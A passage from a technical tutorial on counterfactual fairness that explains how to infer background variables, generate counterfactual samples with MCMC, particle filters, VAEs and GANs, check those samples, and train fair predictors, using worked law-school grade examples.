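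Hidden common causes can also bias the coefficients, though the bias does not always reach the counterfactual sample. Suppose an unrecorded ability raises both grades and test scores, so that u_L equals 2u_G plus independent noise. The regression then gives

L = 13.6 − 3.2A + 7G

instead of the true coefficients −4 and 5. But changing A from 1 to 0 still raises L by 3.2 + 7 × 0.4 = 6 points. The two biases cancel because the total effect is simply the difference in average test scores between the groups. They would not cancel if the modeller kept grades fixed to allow the effect through them, since the correction would then be 3.2 points instead of 4. Nor would they cancel if the hidden cause affected A itself.

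### When more than one value fits the record

The student's record determined the errors exactly, but not every record does. *MultiVerse* calls abduction the hardest of the three steps because it generally requires inferring the joint distribution of all the unobserved variables.

A rounded or incomplete record may leave a range of possible values. Suppose another applicant with A = 1 has a transcript that shows only that their grades were below 3.0. Then 2.8 + u_G is less than 3.0, so u_G is less than 0.2. The school can draw values of u_G from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, discard any that are 0.2 or higher, and add 3.2 to the rest. About 47% of these counterfactual grades are 3.0 or higher. A single counterfactual transcript, marked either "below 3.0" or "3.0 or above", would not show this uncertainty.

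### Sampling a student's latent knowledge

Uncertainty also arises when the model contains a hidden cause such as K, the student's knowledge in the Level 2 law school model. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for K given a student's scores, race R and sex S is

p(K | GPA, LSAT, R, S) ∝ p(K) × p(GPA | K, R, S) × p(LSAT | K, R, S).

The right-hand side is easy to calculate for any one value of K. To turn it into a probability distribution, we divide it by its integral over all values of K, which has no simple formula because the model combines normal and Poisson distributions.

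Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral. In its simplest form, the algorithm starts with a guess for K and repeatedly proposes a nearby value. It accepts the proposal if the right-hand side is larger there. If the right-hand side is smaller, the algorithm accepts with a probability equal to the new right-hand side divided by the old one, and otherwise keeps the current K. After an initial stretch that the modeller discards, the fraction of steps the chain spends in any range of K is approximately that range's posterior probability.

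Kusner and colleagues fitted their model with Stan, a programming language for this kind of inference. They could not use ordinary regression because K is unobserved, so the coefficients and the students' knowledge have to be inferred together. The model also fits the data equally well if the signs of K and its coefficients are all reversed, so a modeller has to specify, for example, that more knowledge raises grades.

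The later result may help fit the coefficients, but Kusner and colleagues argue that it should not be used to estimate an individual student's background variables. Using it would make the estimate of K more precise for past students, but the school will not have this result for new applicants.

### Keeping the noise or drawing it again

Uncertainty about K does not by itself make the counterfactual grades uncertain. Suppose the student's grade error has two parts,

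u_G = 0.3K + e,

where K has a standard normal distribution and e is independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.4. The total standard deviation is still 0.5. For the student with u_G = 0.2, the posterior for K is normal with mean 0.24 and standard deviation 0.8, so the school knows little about this student's knowledge. But whatever K is, e must make up the rest of the 0.2. If the method keeps both fixed, every draw gives the same counterfactual grade, 3.4.

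Kusner and colleagues also allow the modeller to replace exact equations with conditional distributions. The modeller then draws K from its posterior and generates new scores with new noise. The counterfactual grades now average 3.27, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The average is lower because the new grades leave out the part of the 0.2 that the method attributes to noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the noise enters the model.

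Pearl's three steps, strictly applied, keep the original value of e. Whether that is better than drawing a new value depends on what the noise represents. Drawing again is reasonable if e is luck in which examiner marked the papers, but it discards something real about the student if e includes work habits that the modeller left out.

Even with A left at 1, grades generated with new noise would average 2.87 for this student instead of 3.0. Comparing the real record with a counterfactual generated this way would therefore mix the effect of A with the effect of the new noise. Kusner and colleagues avoided this problem in their law school test by generating both sets of scores.

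### The procedure in steps

For a person with protected attribute a and features x, the general procedure is:

1. Fit the structural equations and the distribution of the background variables to the training data.
2. Draw a set of background values u from the posterior distribution given x and a. If only one set fits the record, solve for it instead.
3. Replace the equation for A with another value, a′.
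4. Recompute each descendant of A in causal order, using u and the new values of its causes. Leave all other features unchanged.
5. Store the new record, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same u for any remaining values of A.
6. Unless u was unique, return to step 2 until there are m draws.

A person thus has m counterfactual samples for each alternative value of A, unless u was unique. Kusner and colleagues' training algorithm replaces each training record with m copies, each with its own draw of the background variables. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* instead uses a single deterministic counterfactual per person and graph, to isolate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of graph.

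Step 1 can sample the equations instead of fixing them. For categorical data, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC, to draw both the equations and the distribution of the background variables from their posterior. When the equations are too complicated to specify by hand, modellers often use neural networks for steps 1 and 2.

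### Simulation with a particle filter

Suppose a third applicant has A = 1 and L = 30, but no grades on file. Substituting the equation for G into the equation for L gives

30 = 30 + 5u_G + u_L,

so u_L must equal −5u_G. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, but the chance of a random draw doing so exactly is zero. Discarding draws that do not match, which worked for the transcript, would discard everything.

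Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2024), in *Simulating Counterfactuals*, handle this by drawing some background variables at random and solving for the others. Here, the school would draw u_G and set u_L to −5u_G. A draw of u_G = 0.2 gives u_L = −1, while u_G = −0.6 gives u_L = 3. If u_L is normally distributed around zero, the first pair should receive more weight because −1 is more plausible than 3. Every pair gives a counterfactual test score of 36, but the counterfactual grade varies with u_G.

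The full algorithm is a particle filter, a method that maintains a large set of candidate answers, called particles, and updates it as each piece of evidence comes in:

1. Draw n candidates for the background variables that affect more than one observed variable.
2. Go through the variables in causal order. If the record does not contain a variable, simulate it for each candidate.
3. If the record contains a continuous variable, solve for the error that makes each candidate match it exactly. Additive equations need only subtraction; for others, the algorithm searches numerically.
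4. Weight each candidate by how probable that value was, given the causes of the variable. In an additive model, this is the probability density of the error. Then draw n candidates with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
5. If the record contains a variable with separate categories, simulate it and draw n candidates with replacement from those that match.
6. After the last variable, change A and recompute its descendants for every remaining candidate.

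The algorithm by Karvanen and colleagues requires fully specified equations and error distributions. Each observed variable must have its own error term, and any continuous variable used as evidence must always increase when its error term does. The algorithm can handle hidden common causes and a mixture of continuous and categorical variables, with almost no tuning. Under mild conditions, the average squared error of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n.

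Many problems do not need the particle filter. Subtraction is enough if the record is complete, the equations are additive and all the errors are separate. Karvanen and colleagues note that exact formulas also exist in special cases, such as when all the variables are categorical or normally distributed. The applicant with missing grades is one of these cases if the errors are normal. The particle filter is useful when a problem combines continuous evidence, hidden common causes and unusual equations or distributions. MCMC over the shared background variables is an alternative in that case, and *MultiVerse* uses importance sampling, which draws candidates from a convenient distribution and reweights them.

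Karvanen and colleagues tested the filter on randomly generated models with normal errors, where they could calculate the correct answer. With ten observed variables, nine of them used as evidence, 10,000 candidates reproduced the correct spread on average. With fifty variables, nine of them again used as evidence, repeated resampling left copies of just a few candidates, and only 4% of the final set was unique. With 1,000 candidates, the average standard deviation was 0.38 when it should have been 1. A million candidates raised it to 0.95, but each run took 121 seconds on average. The filter has to run separately for each person, so at that speed a dataset the size of the law school survey would take about a month on one machine.

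They also applied the method to credit scoring, using simulated data. They trained three models to predict whether a borrower would default, then computed the predictions for 1,000 applicants under every combination of gender and ethnicity. With the model that used every variable, the predicted probability of default for a single applicant differed by as much as 0.57. Removing gender and ethnicity from the inputs reduced this maximum to 0.25. The median difference was about 0.0003 in both cases, so checking a typical applicant would not reveal the problem.

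The third model used only non-sensitive direct causes of default, such as income and savings. The fairness definition in the test held those causes fixed, so the model's predictions could not change. Under ordinary counterfactual fairness, those causes could change, because gender and ethnicity affect education and employment in the simulated world, which in turn affect income.

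## Fitting generative models that produce the samples

The law school model had two scores and linear equations. A hospital record can have hundreds of thousands of columns, too many for anyone to write by hand an equation for how race or sex affects each one. Neural networks can estimate these equations from data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The modeller still has to supply a causal graph, or at least a list of the variables that descend from A. The network then learns the strength and form of the effects.

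Many of these generators assume the same simple graph, in which the protected attribute A and a hidden variable U are independent and both affect the features X and the outcome Y. Here U is a latent code, a short list of numbers meant to hold everything relevant about a person that A did not cause, rather than a single named trait such as knowledge.

### Encoders and decoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder takes a person's record and returns a probability distribution over their latent code, and the decoder takes a code and a value of A and returns a record. During training, the decoder receives the person's real value of A and learns to reproduce their real record. To generate a counterfactual after training, the modeller draws a code from the encoder's distribution (abduction), replaces A (action) and runs the decoder (prediction).

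For a person with features x, protected attribute a and outcome y, the usual loss is

−E[ log p(x | u, a) + log p(y | u, a) ] + KL( q(u | x, a) ‖ p(u) ).

q(u | x, a) is the encoder's distribution, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The first term is large when the decoder gives the real record a low probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(u), which is usually a standard normal distribution.

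This loss can be low even when the counterfactual samples are useless. In the law school example, the student's grade of 3.0 should become 3.4 when A changes from 1 to 0. Suppose the encoder copies the grade into the code and the decoder copies it back out. The reconstruction is perfect, but the decoder does not use A, so changing A leaves the grade at 3.0. The decoder can reconstruct the grade without A because the code already contains A's effect, averaging 2.8 in one group and 3.2 in the other. If the code had to have the same distribution in both groups, it could not contain that difference, and the decoder would have to get the 0.4 points from A.

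The KL term discourages such copying to some extent, because information that the decoder already gets from A moves the codes away from the prior for no benefit. This pressure is often too weak. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, therefore added an explicit penalty. Their model, which later papers call mCEVAE, minimises the average over all training records of

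−E[ λ₁ log p(x | u, a) + λ₂ log p(y | u, a) ] + λ₃ MMD( q(u), p(u) ) + λ₄ Σₖ MMD( q(u | A = k), p(u) ).

The modeller chooses the weights λ. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions by comparing the similarity of samples within each distribution to the similarity of samples across the two. The last term compares each group's codes with the same prior, so it is small only when all groups have nearly the same distribution of codes.

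The third term replaces the KL divergence, which acts on each person separately and can push every person's distribution all the way to the prior. A code drawn from that distribution then contains no information about the person. The new term requires only that the distribution of codes across the whole population match the prior.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on 129,633 adult inpatients at Stanford. The records had 368,117 features, most of them showing whether a diagnosis, prescription or test appeared in the patient's history. The predictors estimated whether a patient would stay at least seven days and whether they would die in hospital. The team trained each predictor to give similar predictions for a real patient and a counterfactual patient with the same outcome.

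The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. With race as the protected attribute, AUC for long stays barely fell, from 0.851 for an ordinary predictor to about 0.844. For deaths, it fell from 0.893 to 0.80 with the strongest fairness penalties. More than a third of that drop was present with the penalty set to zero, when the predictor trained on generated patients as well as real ones. Imperfect samples may therefore explain some of the loss of accuracy that seems to come from enforcing fairness, particularly for deaths, which occurred in only 2.3% of patients.

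### Features that A does not cause

A strict independence penalty can remove too much information from the code. Age, for example, may be associated with sex without being caused by it. Age should then stay the same in the counterfactual sample, but a code that is independent of sex cannot fully represent age. The decoder will reproduce age poorly or change it when sex changes.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, introduced DCEVAE, a model that gives each person two codes. One represents the features that descend from the protected attribute A and must be independent of A. The other represents the remaining features and may be correlated with A. When A changes, the method recomputes the descendants and leaves the other features unchanged.

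To enforce the independence, Kim and colleagues add a second loss to the usual one:

β KL( q(a, u_r, u_d) ‖ q(a, u_r) q(u_d) ).

Here u_d is the code for the descendants, u_r is the code for the other features, and β is a weight. The divergence is zero when u_d is independent of both A and u_r. It is hard to calculate directly, so another network, called a discriminator, estimates it. The discriminator learns to distinguish real combinations of A, u_r and u_d from combinations in which u_d has been shuffled between people. If it can do no better than chance, shuffling made no difference, so u_d is independent of A and u_r.

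Kim and colleagues illustrated the problem with celebrity portraits, treating "has a moustache" as A. Moustaches are associated with being male but do not make anyone male, so adding one to a woman's portrait should leave her otherwise unchanged. DCEVAE did this, but a conditional VAE, which has no independence penalty, gave the women moustaches and also made them look like men. mCEVAE failed on some of the women because its penalty forced the codes of people with and without moustaches to overlap.

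On the Adult data, the team estimated how much changing sex alters the probability of a high income. The estimate was 0.194 from the real data, 0.183 from DCEVAE and 0.148 from mCEVAE. CEVAE, an older model without the independence penalty, gave only 0.095, as expected if its codes retained part of the effect of sex. A generator given the full causal graph came closest to the real data, at 0.196. These figures are averages, so a generator can match the real data's figure and still produce the wrong counterfactuals for individuals.

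### An adversary that looks for A in the code

The MMD penalty compares whole groups, so it needs many people with each value of A. That makes it unsuitable for a continuous attribute such as age in years. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, replaced it with an adversary, a network that tries to predict A from the code. The encoder and decoder minimise, while the adversary maximises,

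reconstruction loss + λ₃ MMD( q(u), p(u) ) + λ₄ E[ log r(a | u) ],

where r(a | u) is the probability that the adversary gives to the person's real value of A. Training alternates between the two sides. The adversary improves at recovering A, then the encoder changes its codes to make that harder while still allowing the decoder to reproduce X and Y.

Grari and colleagues measured leakage with a correlation coefficient that also detects curved relationships. It is 0 if the code and A are independent and 1 if they are strictly dependent. The table gives the results on test data for encoders that received X, A and Y.

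| Data | Protected attribute | No penalty | MMD penalty | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Bank marketing | Age 30 to 60, or not | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Simulated car insurance | Age group | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The MMD penalty made no difference on the Adult data, and none of the methods brought the coefficient close to zero. Withholding A from the encoder helped the adversary considerably, reducing the coefficient to 0.18, but the reconstruction error for the features rose from 0.079 with no penalty to 0.127. The same trade-off appeared with continuous attributes. In a motor insurance dataset with the driver's age as A, the adversary reduced the coefficient from 0.90 to 0.29, while the reconstruction error rose from 0.25 to 0.47.

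Grari and colleagues use the codes only to generate training samples, and the finished predictor works from a new person's features without a code. The encoder can therefore use Y, despite Kusner and colleagues' advice not to infer a person's background variables from the outcome.

The simulated insurance data allow a much better test than the real datasets, because the true counterfactuals are known. Each of the 5,000 simulated drivers has five hidden traits, such as aggressiveness and inattention, and four recorded features, such as average speed and the age of the vehicle. Grari and colleagues trained predictors on samples from each generator, then measured the squared difference in log-odds between the predictions for the drivers and for their true counterfactuals.

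| Samples used in training | Accuracy | Gap on generated samples | Gap on true counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary predictor) | 99.5% | 0.143 | 0.184 |
| From codes with no penalty | 95.9% | 0.076 | 0.133 |
| From codes with the MMD penalty | 99.3% | 0.089 | 0.156 |
| From codes trained against the adversary | 93.2% | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

Predictors trained with the first two generators learned to ignore a change that was only partly the effect of A, so most of the true gap remained. Training with the adversary's samples removed almost all of it but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. In every row, the gap measured on generated samples was smaller than the true gap. Nobody can calculate the true gap (last column) on real data, so a modeller who relied on generated samples there would have thought each predictor fairer than it was.

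### Generating the counterfactual directly

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces artificial data and a discriminator that tries to distinguish this data from real data. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) uses a GAN to avoid latent codes. It splits the features into the descendants of A, called mediators M, and the other features X. The generator takes X, A and M and returns two versions of the mediators, one for each value of A. In the law school example, it would take a student's real grade and return a grade for A = 0 and a grade for A = 1.

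One of the two versions corresponds to the student's real value of A, and the procedure replaces it with the real grade. The discriminator then receives the pair and has to work out which grade is real. Writing M̃ for the pair, and G(X, A, M)_A for the generator's own version of the real mediators, the training problem is

min over G, max over D of E[ log D(X, M̃)_A ] + α E‖ M − G(X, A, M)_A ‖².

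D(X, M̃)_A is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct answer. The second term, weighted by α, also makes the generator reproduce the real mediators, which stabilises training.

The discriminator loses its advantage when the generated grades for students with A = 1 have the same distribution as the real grades of similar students with A = 0, and vice versa. Because the generator adds no random noise, it has to produce the right spread by transforming each student's own grade rather than drawing a plausible grade from the other group. The approach assumes that both values of A occur among people with the same X, and that no hidden common cause links A to the mediators once X is known.

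Ma and colleagues tested the generator on one fully simulated dataset of 10,000 people and two partly simulated law school datasets of 101,570 people each. They scaled the squared error so that leaving the mediators unchanged would give an error of 1. The generated mediators had errors of 0.14, 0.05 and 0.08, so the generator recovered most of the true change.

They also trained a predictor of reoffending on the COMPAS data. Compared with the official COMPAS score, it reduced the false positive rate for black defendants from 42.0% to 35.2% but raised the false negative rate from 26.9% to 30.3%. These rates do not show whether the generated defendants were correct, since a predictor can lower its false positive rate without a causal model.

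### A separate network for abduction

A neural causal model is a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network. The network for X takes as input the direct causes of X and sampled noise, which plays the role of U. Such a model can represent a wide range of causal systems, but it does not by itself provide a way to perform abduction.

Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, train a second network that takes a record and some random numbers and returns a possible value of U. Different random numbers give different values of U for the same record, so the structural equations do not have to be invertible.

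Three losses, all based on MMD, train the two networks. The first compares generated features with real ones for each value of A. The second compares two sets of triples (X, A, U). In one set, U is random noise and the first network generates X from it. In the other, X is real and the abduction network supplies U. If abduction is correct, the two sets have the same distribution.

The third is a consistency loss, based on a rule that counterfactuals must obey. If we compute everyone's counterfactual under A = a′ and pool the results, we should get the distribution that would follow from setting A to a′ for the whole population:

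Σ P( X(A←a′) | x, a ) P(x, a) = P( X(A←a′) ) = P( X | A = a′ ).

The sum runs over all records, and the second equality holds because A has no causes in this graph. In the law school example, setting A to 0 for everyone must give grades that average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the abduction network overestimated every student's error term by 0.1, the pooled grades would average 3.3 and the consistency loss would rise.

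Kher and colleagues tested their method on the simulated insurance data and on a crime dataset with 121 features and 1,794 training records. A predictor trained with their fairness penalty balanced accuracy and fairness better than one trained with Grari and colleagues' penalty. But both predictors used the new generator, so the comparison does not show whether its samples are better than those of an older generator.

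### A perfect fit can still give the wrong person

Suppose the graph is correct, the data are unlimited and every loss is as low as it can be. The counterfactual samples may still be wrong. Let U be a fair coin, equal to 0 or 1 and independent of A, and consider two models:

Model 1: X = U

Model 2: X = U if A = 0, and X = 1 − U if A = 1

In both models, X is 1 for half the people in each group. Setting A to 0 or 1 for everyone also leaves X at 1 for half of them. No dataset or experiment on X and A can distinguish the models, and both satisfy the consistency rule.

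For a person with A = 1 and X = 1, Model 1 implies that U is 1, so X would still have been 1 if A had been 0. Model 2 implies that U is 0, so X would have been 0. The two models give different counterfactuals for every person, so they also differ in which predictors are fair. Using X itself as the prediction is counterfactually fair under Model 1 but not under Model 2, where changing A changes every person's prediction.

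Something like Model 2 could arise in a job interview. If interviewers reward assertiveness in men and penalise it in women, the same trait raises men's ratings and lowers women's. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge in their own work the general problem that a learned model can match the observed data and still differ arbitrarily from the true process. A predictor that is fair according to the model may therefore be unfair in reality.

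Even if the code is independent of A, the data do not determine the counterfactual samples. Suppose the code is a pair of independent standard normal numbers. We can rotate the pair by 90 degrees for everyone with A = 1 and have the decoder rotate it back whenever A = 1. The reconstructions and the distribution of codes in each group stay the same. But when the decoder receives a rotated code with A = 0, it does not rotate it back, so the counterfactual sample changes. Other angles give other counterfactual samples and fit the data equally well.

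The modeller has to restrict the equations to get a unique answer. Assuming additive errors is enough, because subtraction then recovers each person's U, as in the worked example. Model 2 does not have this form because U has a positive sign in one group and a negative sign in the other.

A weaker restriction also works for a continuous feature with a single error term. If the feature always increases with the error, whatever the value of A, people keep their rank within their group when A changes. The student with a grade of 3.0 is at about the 66th percentile of the group with A = 1, so their counterfactual grade is 3.4, the 66th percentile of the other group. Unlike an additive model, this restriction allows the effect of A to differ between strong and weak students.

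Invertibility alone is weaker still. It means that a record and a value of A determine U exactly, as in a normalising flow, a type of network that can run backwards as well as forwards. Both coin models are invertible, so this restriction does not choose between them. Ma and colleagues prove that for a single continuous mediator with an invertible, smooth equation, exactly two counterfactuals fit the data:

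m′ = F⁻¹( F(m; x, a); x, a′ ) or m′ = F⁻¹( 1 − F(m; x, a); x, a′ ).

F(m; x, a) is the share of people with X = x and A = a whose mediator is at most m, and F⁻¹ converts a share back into a mediator value. The first formula keeps the person's rank and the second reverses it. Reversing the rank moves our student from the 66th percentile to the 34th, which gives a counterfactual grade of 3.0 instead of 3.4. With several mediators, there are infinitely many solutions.

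Ma and colleagues note that the two answers are close when the mediator varies little among people with the same X and A. It varied little in their fully simulated data, where its error term was very small, so the low errors in that test are weak evidence about harder cases. In the law school example, where grades vary much more, the two answers differ by 0.8 grade points on average, twice the effect of A.

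Their remedy is to train ten GANs and penalise the predictor for the largest gap any of them produces. This protects against both answers if the ten generators include both. But the answer a generator gives depends on its starting weights and the training procedure, so all ten could give the same one.

Kher and colleagues offer another way to choose among models that fit equally well. Their optional fourth loss is the distance between each person's real and counterfactual features, so the model that changes people's features least has the lowest total loss. That would be Model 1, which changes nobody's X. In the grades example, keeping ranks would have a lower loss than reversing them, because keeping ranks changes every grade by 0.4, while reversing them changes grades by 0.86 on average.

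Kher and colleagues report that the samples look more plausible with this loss. That is a reason to use it by default, but it is not evidence about which model is true, and in the interview example using it would lead to the wrong model. If the weight on the distance is too large, the generator returns to the shortcut of flipping A and leaving the grades unchanged, because that produces the nearest record.

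### Checking the samples

No check can establish that individual counterfactuals are correct, but several can show that a generator has failed. To test for leakage, the modeller can freeze the trained encoder and fit a new classifier to predict A from the codes of people outside the training data. If the two groups are equally large, accuracy well above 50% means the codes still reveal A. The classifier should be new because the encoder may have removed only the information that the adversary used in training could detect. With a two-part code like DCEVAE's, the test applies only to the part that represents descendants of A.

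Giving the decoder a person's code and their real value of A reveals poor reconstruction. If the output differs from the real record by more than the likely effect of A, comparing the record with its counterfactual mostly measures the decoder's errors. Grari and colleagues and Kher and colleagues reduce this problem in their fairness penalties by comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the real record. Comparing with the reconstruction does not help if the decoder ignores the code. A sign of this is that very different people with the same value of A receive almost the same counterfactual record.

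Some samples describe implausible people, such as a female "husband" in the Adult data. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) look for such cases with rules that an algorithm extracts from frequent patterns in the real data. They compare their own generator, which needs no causal graph, with a conditional VAE and a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic records in many small steps. To alter an existing record, they add some noise to it and have the model remove the noise under the new value of A. These are the results for changing sex on the Adult data.

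| Generator | Samples that obey the rules | Average distance from the real record | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional VAE | 100% | 3.47 | 17.5 |
| Diffusion model | 82.8% | 3.87 | 0.7 |
| TabChange | 99.8% | 2.75 | 46.4 |

If A shares enough information with another column, TabChange trains an encoder against an adversary, much as Grari and colleagues do. Otherwise it only flips A. Dahal and Kacker count a sample as valid if it obeys the rules and no competing method produces a closer sample that also obeys them. By this measure TabChange did best in 8 of 11 tests, but in 5 of those 8 it had only flipped A. For race on the COMPAS data, this gave a perfect score for samples in which prior arrests stayed the same. All of those samples are wrong if race affects arrests, as Chiappa and Isaac argue.

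Closeness can mislead even as a test of realism. On a German credit dataset, flipping A broke the rules in more than half the records, while the conditional VAE broke them in only 15% to 21%. TabChange still scored higher, because its samples were closer to the originals when they obeyed the rules. The rules are also limited, because they describe combinations that are common today, and discrimination may have made a correct counterfactual rare.

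Comparing whole groups avoids relying on closeness. If A has no causes in the graph, the counterfactual samples of people with A = 1 should have the same distribution as the real records of people with A = 0, including the relationships between columns. If A is associated with features that it does not cause, the modeller should compare people who share those features. The modeller can also train several generators from different starting weights and compare their samples person by person. If the generators fit the data equally well but produce different counterfactuals for the same person, the equations need a further restriction, or the predictor has to satisfy the fairness requirement under every generator.

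## Choosing labels and a training objective

Every person in the training data now has a real record and at least one counterfactual sample. The modeller still has to decide how the predictor will use them and which label (the outcome to learn) to give each counterfactual sample. For the student in the worked example, the recorded result is 0.1, but the causal model gives 0.6 for the same student with A = 0.

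The table shows what each method would predict for this student if the samples were correct, the data were unlimited and the predictor could take any form.

| How training uses the samples | Real record (A = 1) | Counterfactual sample (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Adds them to the data, with labels from the model | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Adds them to the data, with the recorded label | 0.35 | 0.35 |
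| Penalises the squared difference within each pair (weight 1) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Keeps only the inferred background variables | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Summarises both records symmetrically | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Averages the predictions for both records | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Moves everyone to A = 0 before training | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These figures are easier to follow with the later result written in terms of A and the errors alone. Substituting the equations for grades and test scores into the equation for Y gives

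Y = 0.54 − 0.5A + 0.45u_G + 0.03u_L + u_Y.

The student has u_G = 0.2 and u_L = −1, so the expected result is 0.1 with A = 1 and 0.6 with A = 0.

### Training on the background variables alone

Kusner and colleagues give their training algorithm the name FairLearning. It has three steps:

1. Replace each training record with m copies, each with its own draw of the background values and all with the recorded label.
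2. Fit the predictor to these copies, using only the background values and any features that A does not influence.
3. For a new person, draw background values in the same way and average the predictions.

In the law school example one draw is enough, because the record determines the errors. Regressing the recorded results on u_G and u_L gives

Ŷ = 0.29 + 0.45u_G + 0.03u_L,

which is 0.35 for the student. The recorded results still contain the 0.5 points that A = 1 costs a student, but the errors are independent of A, so the regression cannot tell which students lost them. The loss ends up in the intercept instead. Half the students lose 0.5, so everyone's prediction is 0.25 lower than it would be if nobody did. If only 20% of students had A = 1, the intercept would be 0.44 and the student's prediction 0.5.

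This predictor is counterfactually fair, but discrimination still affects it. It overestimates the results of students with A = 1 by 0.25 on average and underestimates those of other students by the same amount. The averaging also applies to slopes. In the interview example, where assertiveness raises men's ratings and lowers women's, the fitted slope on assertiveness is zero if the two effects are equally large and half the candidates are women.

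### Adding the samples to the training data

Another option is augmentation, which adds the counterfactual samples to the training data and fits an ordinary predictor to the larger dataset. Whether this works depends on the labels.

Consider everyone with the same background values u. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of people with A = 1 and A = 0, μ₁(u) and μ₀(u) the two groups' average outcomes, and x₁(u) and x₀(u) their features. After augmentation, the record (x₁(u), A = 1) appears both as the real record of people with A = 1 and as the counterfactual sample of people with A = 0. A flexible predictor trained with squared error learns the average label for each record.

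If the causal model generates the samples' labels, both kinds of copy have the average label μ₁(u). The predictor therefore learns μ₁(u) for this record and μ₀(u) for the matching record with A = 0, as it would without the samples. It still gives the student 0.1 and the counterfactual sample 0.6, because augmentation has only added more examples of the biased rule. When the two groups are equally large, as here, the augmented data have the same distribution as the original data, so even an inflexible predictor would learn nothing new.

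Now suppose that each sample keeps the person's recorded label. Of the copies of (x₁(u), A = 1), a share p₁ are real records with average label μ₁(u). The other copies are samples of people with A = 0, whose labels average μ₀(u). The average label is

p₁μ₁(u) + p₀μ₀(u).

The record (x₀(u), A = 0) has the same average label because the same people contribute to it, with their real and counterfactual copies exchanged. The best predictor therefore gives both records the same prediction, which depends only on u. For the student, this prediction is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, the same as FairLearning's. The argument also holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes, because the average label minimises that too.

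This derivation requires correct samples and a predictor flexible enough to represent the average. It also requires that the features and A together determine U. Otherwise, one record can describe people with different values of U, and the mix of those values can differ between a record and its counterfactual. If A is associated with U, p₁ and p₀ become the shares among people with that u, but the predictor still gives both records the same answer.

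The predictor must also have A as an input. In the red car example, both copies of a driver would have the label 3U, since race does not affect accidents. The augmented data then have the same distribution as the original data. A regression on X alone is therefore as unfair as before, but a regression on both X and A makes the same prediction for both copies.

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) also recommend keeping the recorded label, because a fair predictor must give both records the same prediction. They prove that if the predictor is already required to be fair, training on the augmented data leads to the same solution as training on the real data. Under the conditions of the algebra above, the predictor becomes fair even without that requirement. The added copy must have the changed value of A, which is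 easy to get wrong in code. The training formula in the main text of their paper leaves A unchanged, but their proof and experiments change it.

Some methods search for a counterfactual among real people's records instead of generating one. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes a search guided by the label and the protected attribute. A real match is a plausible record, but matching on the label is risky when A affects the outcome. For example, a student with A = 0 and a result of 0.1 is on average weaker than our student, who got the same result despite a disadvantage.

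Augmentation can also balance whole groups without pairing each person with their own counterfactual. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) added synthetic chest X-rays to a deliberately biased dataset until pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was equally common in both sexes. The fairness gap between the sexes fell only slightly with every generator tested. One generator made age depend on disease, so it produced mostly young healthy patients and old sick ones, and it did worst on fairness by age.

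### Penalising the difference within each pair

A penalty avoids the question of how to label the samples. The predictor f learns from the real records and labels, and the samples appear only in a second term:

average of [ loss( y, f(x, a) ) + λ( f(x, a) − f(x̌, ǎ) )² ],

where (x̌, ǎ) is the counterfactual sample and λ is a weight that the modeller chooses. Pfohl and colleagues and Grari and colleagues trained their predictors with penalties of this kind.

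For students with the same errors as ours, let f₁ and f₀ be the predictions with A = 1 and A = 0. Training minimises

½(f₁ − 0.1)² + ½(f₀ − 0.6)² + λ(f₁ − f₀)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives f₁ + f₀ = 0.7 and a gap of 0.5 / (1 + 4λ). With λ = 1 the predictions are 0.30 and 0.40. With λ = 10 they differ by only 0.012, but no finite λ makes them equal. In this example, a penalty on the absolute difference closes the gap once λ reaches 0.25.

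The weight λ lets a modeller accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy, which the exactly fair methods do not allow. It also makes comparisons harder, because a result for one value of λ is a poor guide to what the penalty could achieve with another.

### A summary that is the same from either record

Zuo and colleagues instead change the predictor's inputs. For each person, their method draws background values u, generates the sample for every other value of A, and combines the real and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, one that gives the same result in whatever order its inputs come. The average is the usual choice. The predictor receives

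R = [ s(x, x̌), u ],

where s is the symmetric function. The student's average grade is (3.0 + 3.4) / 2 = 3.2 and the average test score is (30 + 36) / 2 = 33. Starting from the counterfactual sample gives the same two averages and the same u.

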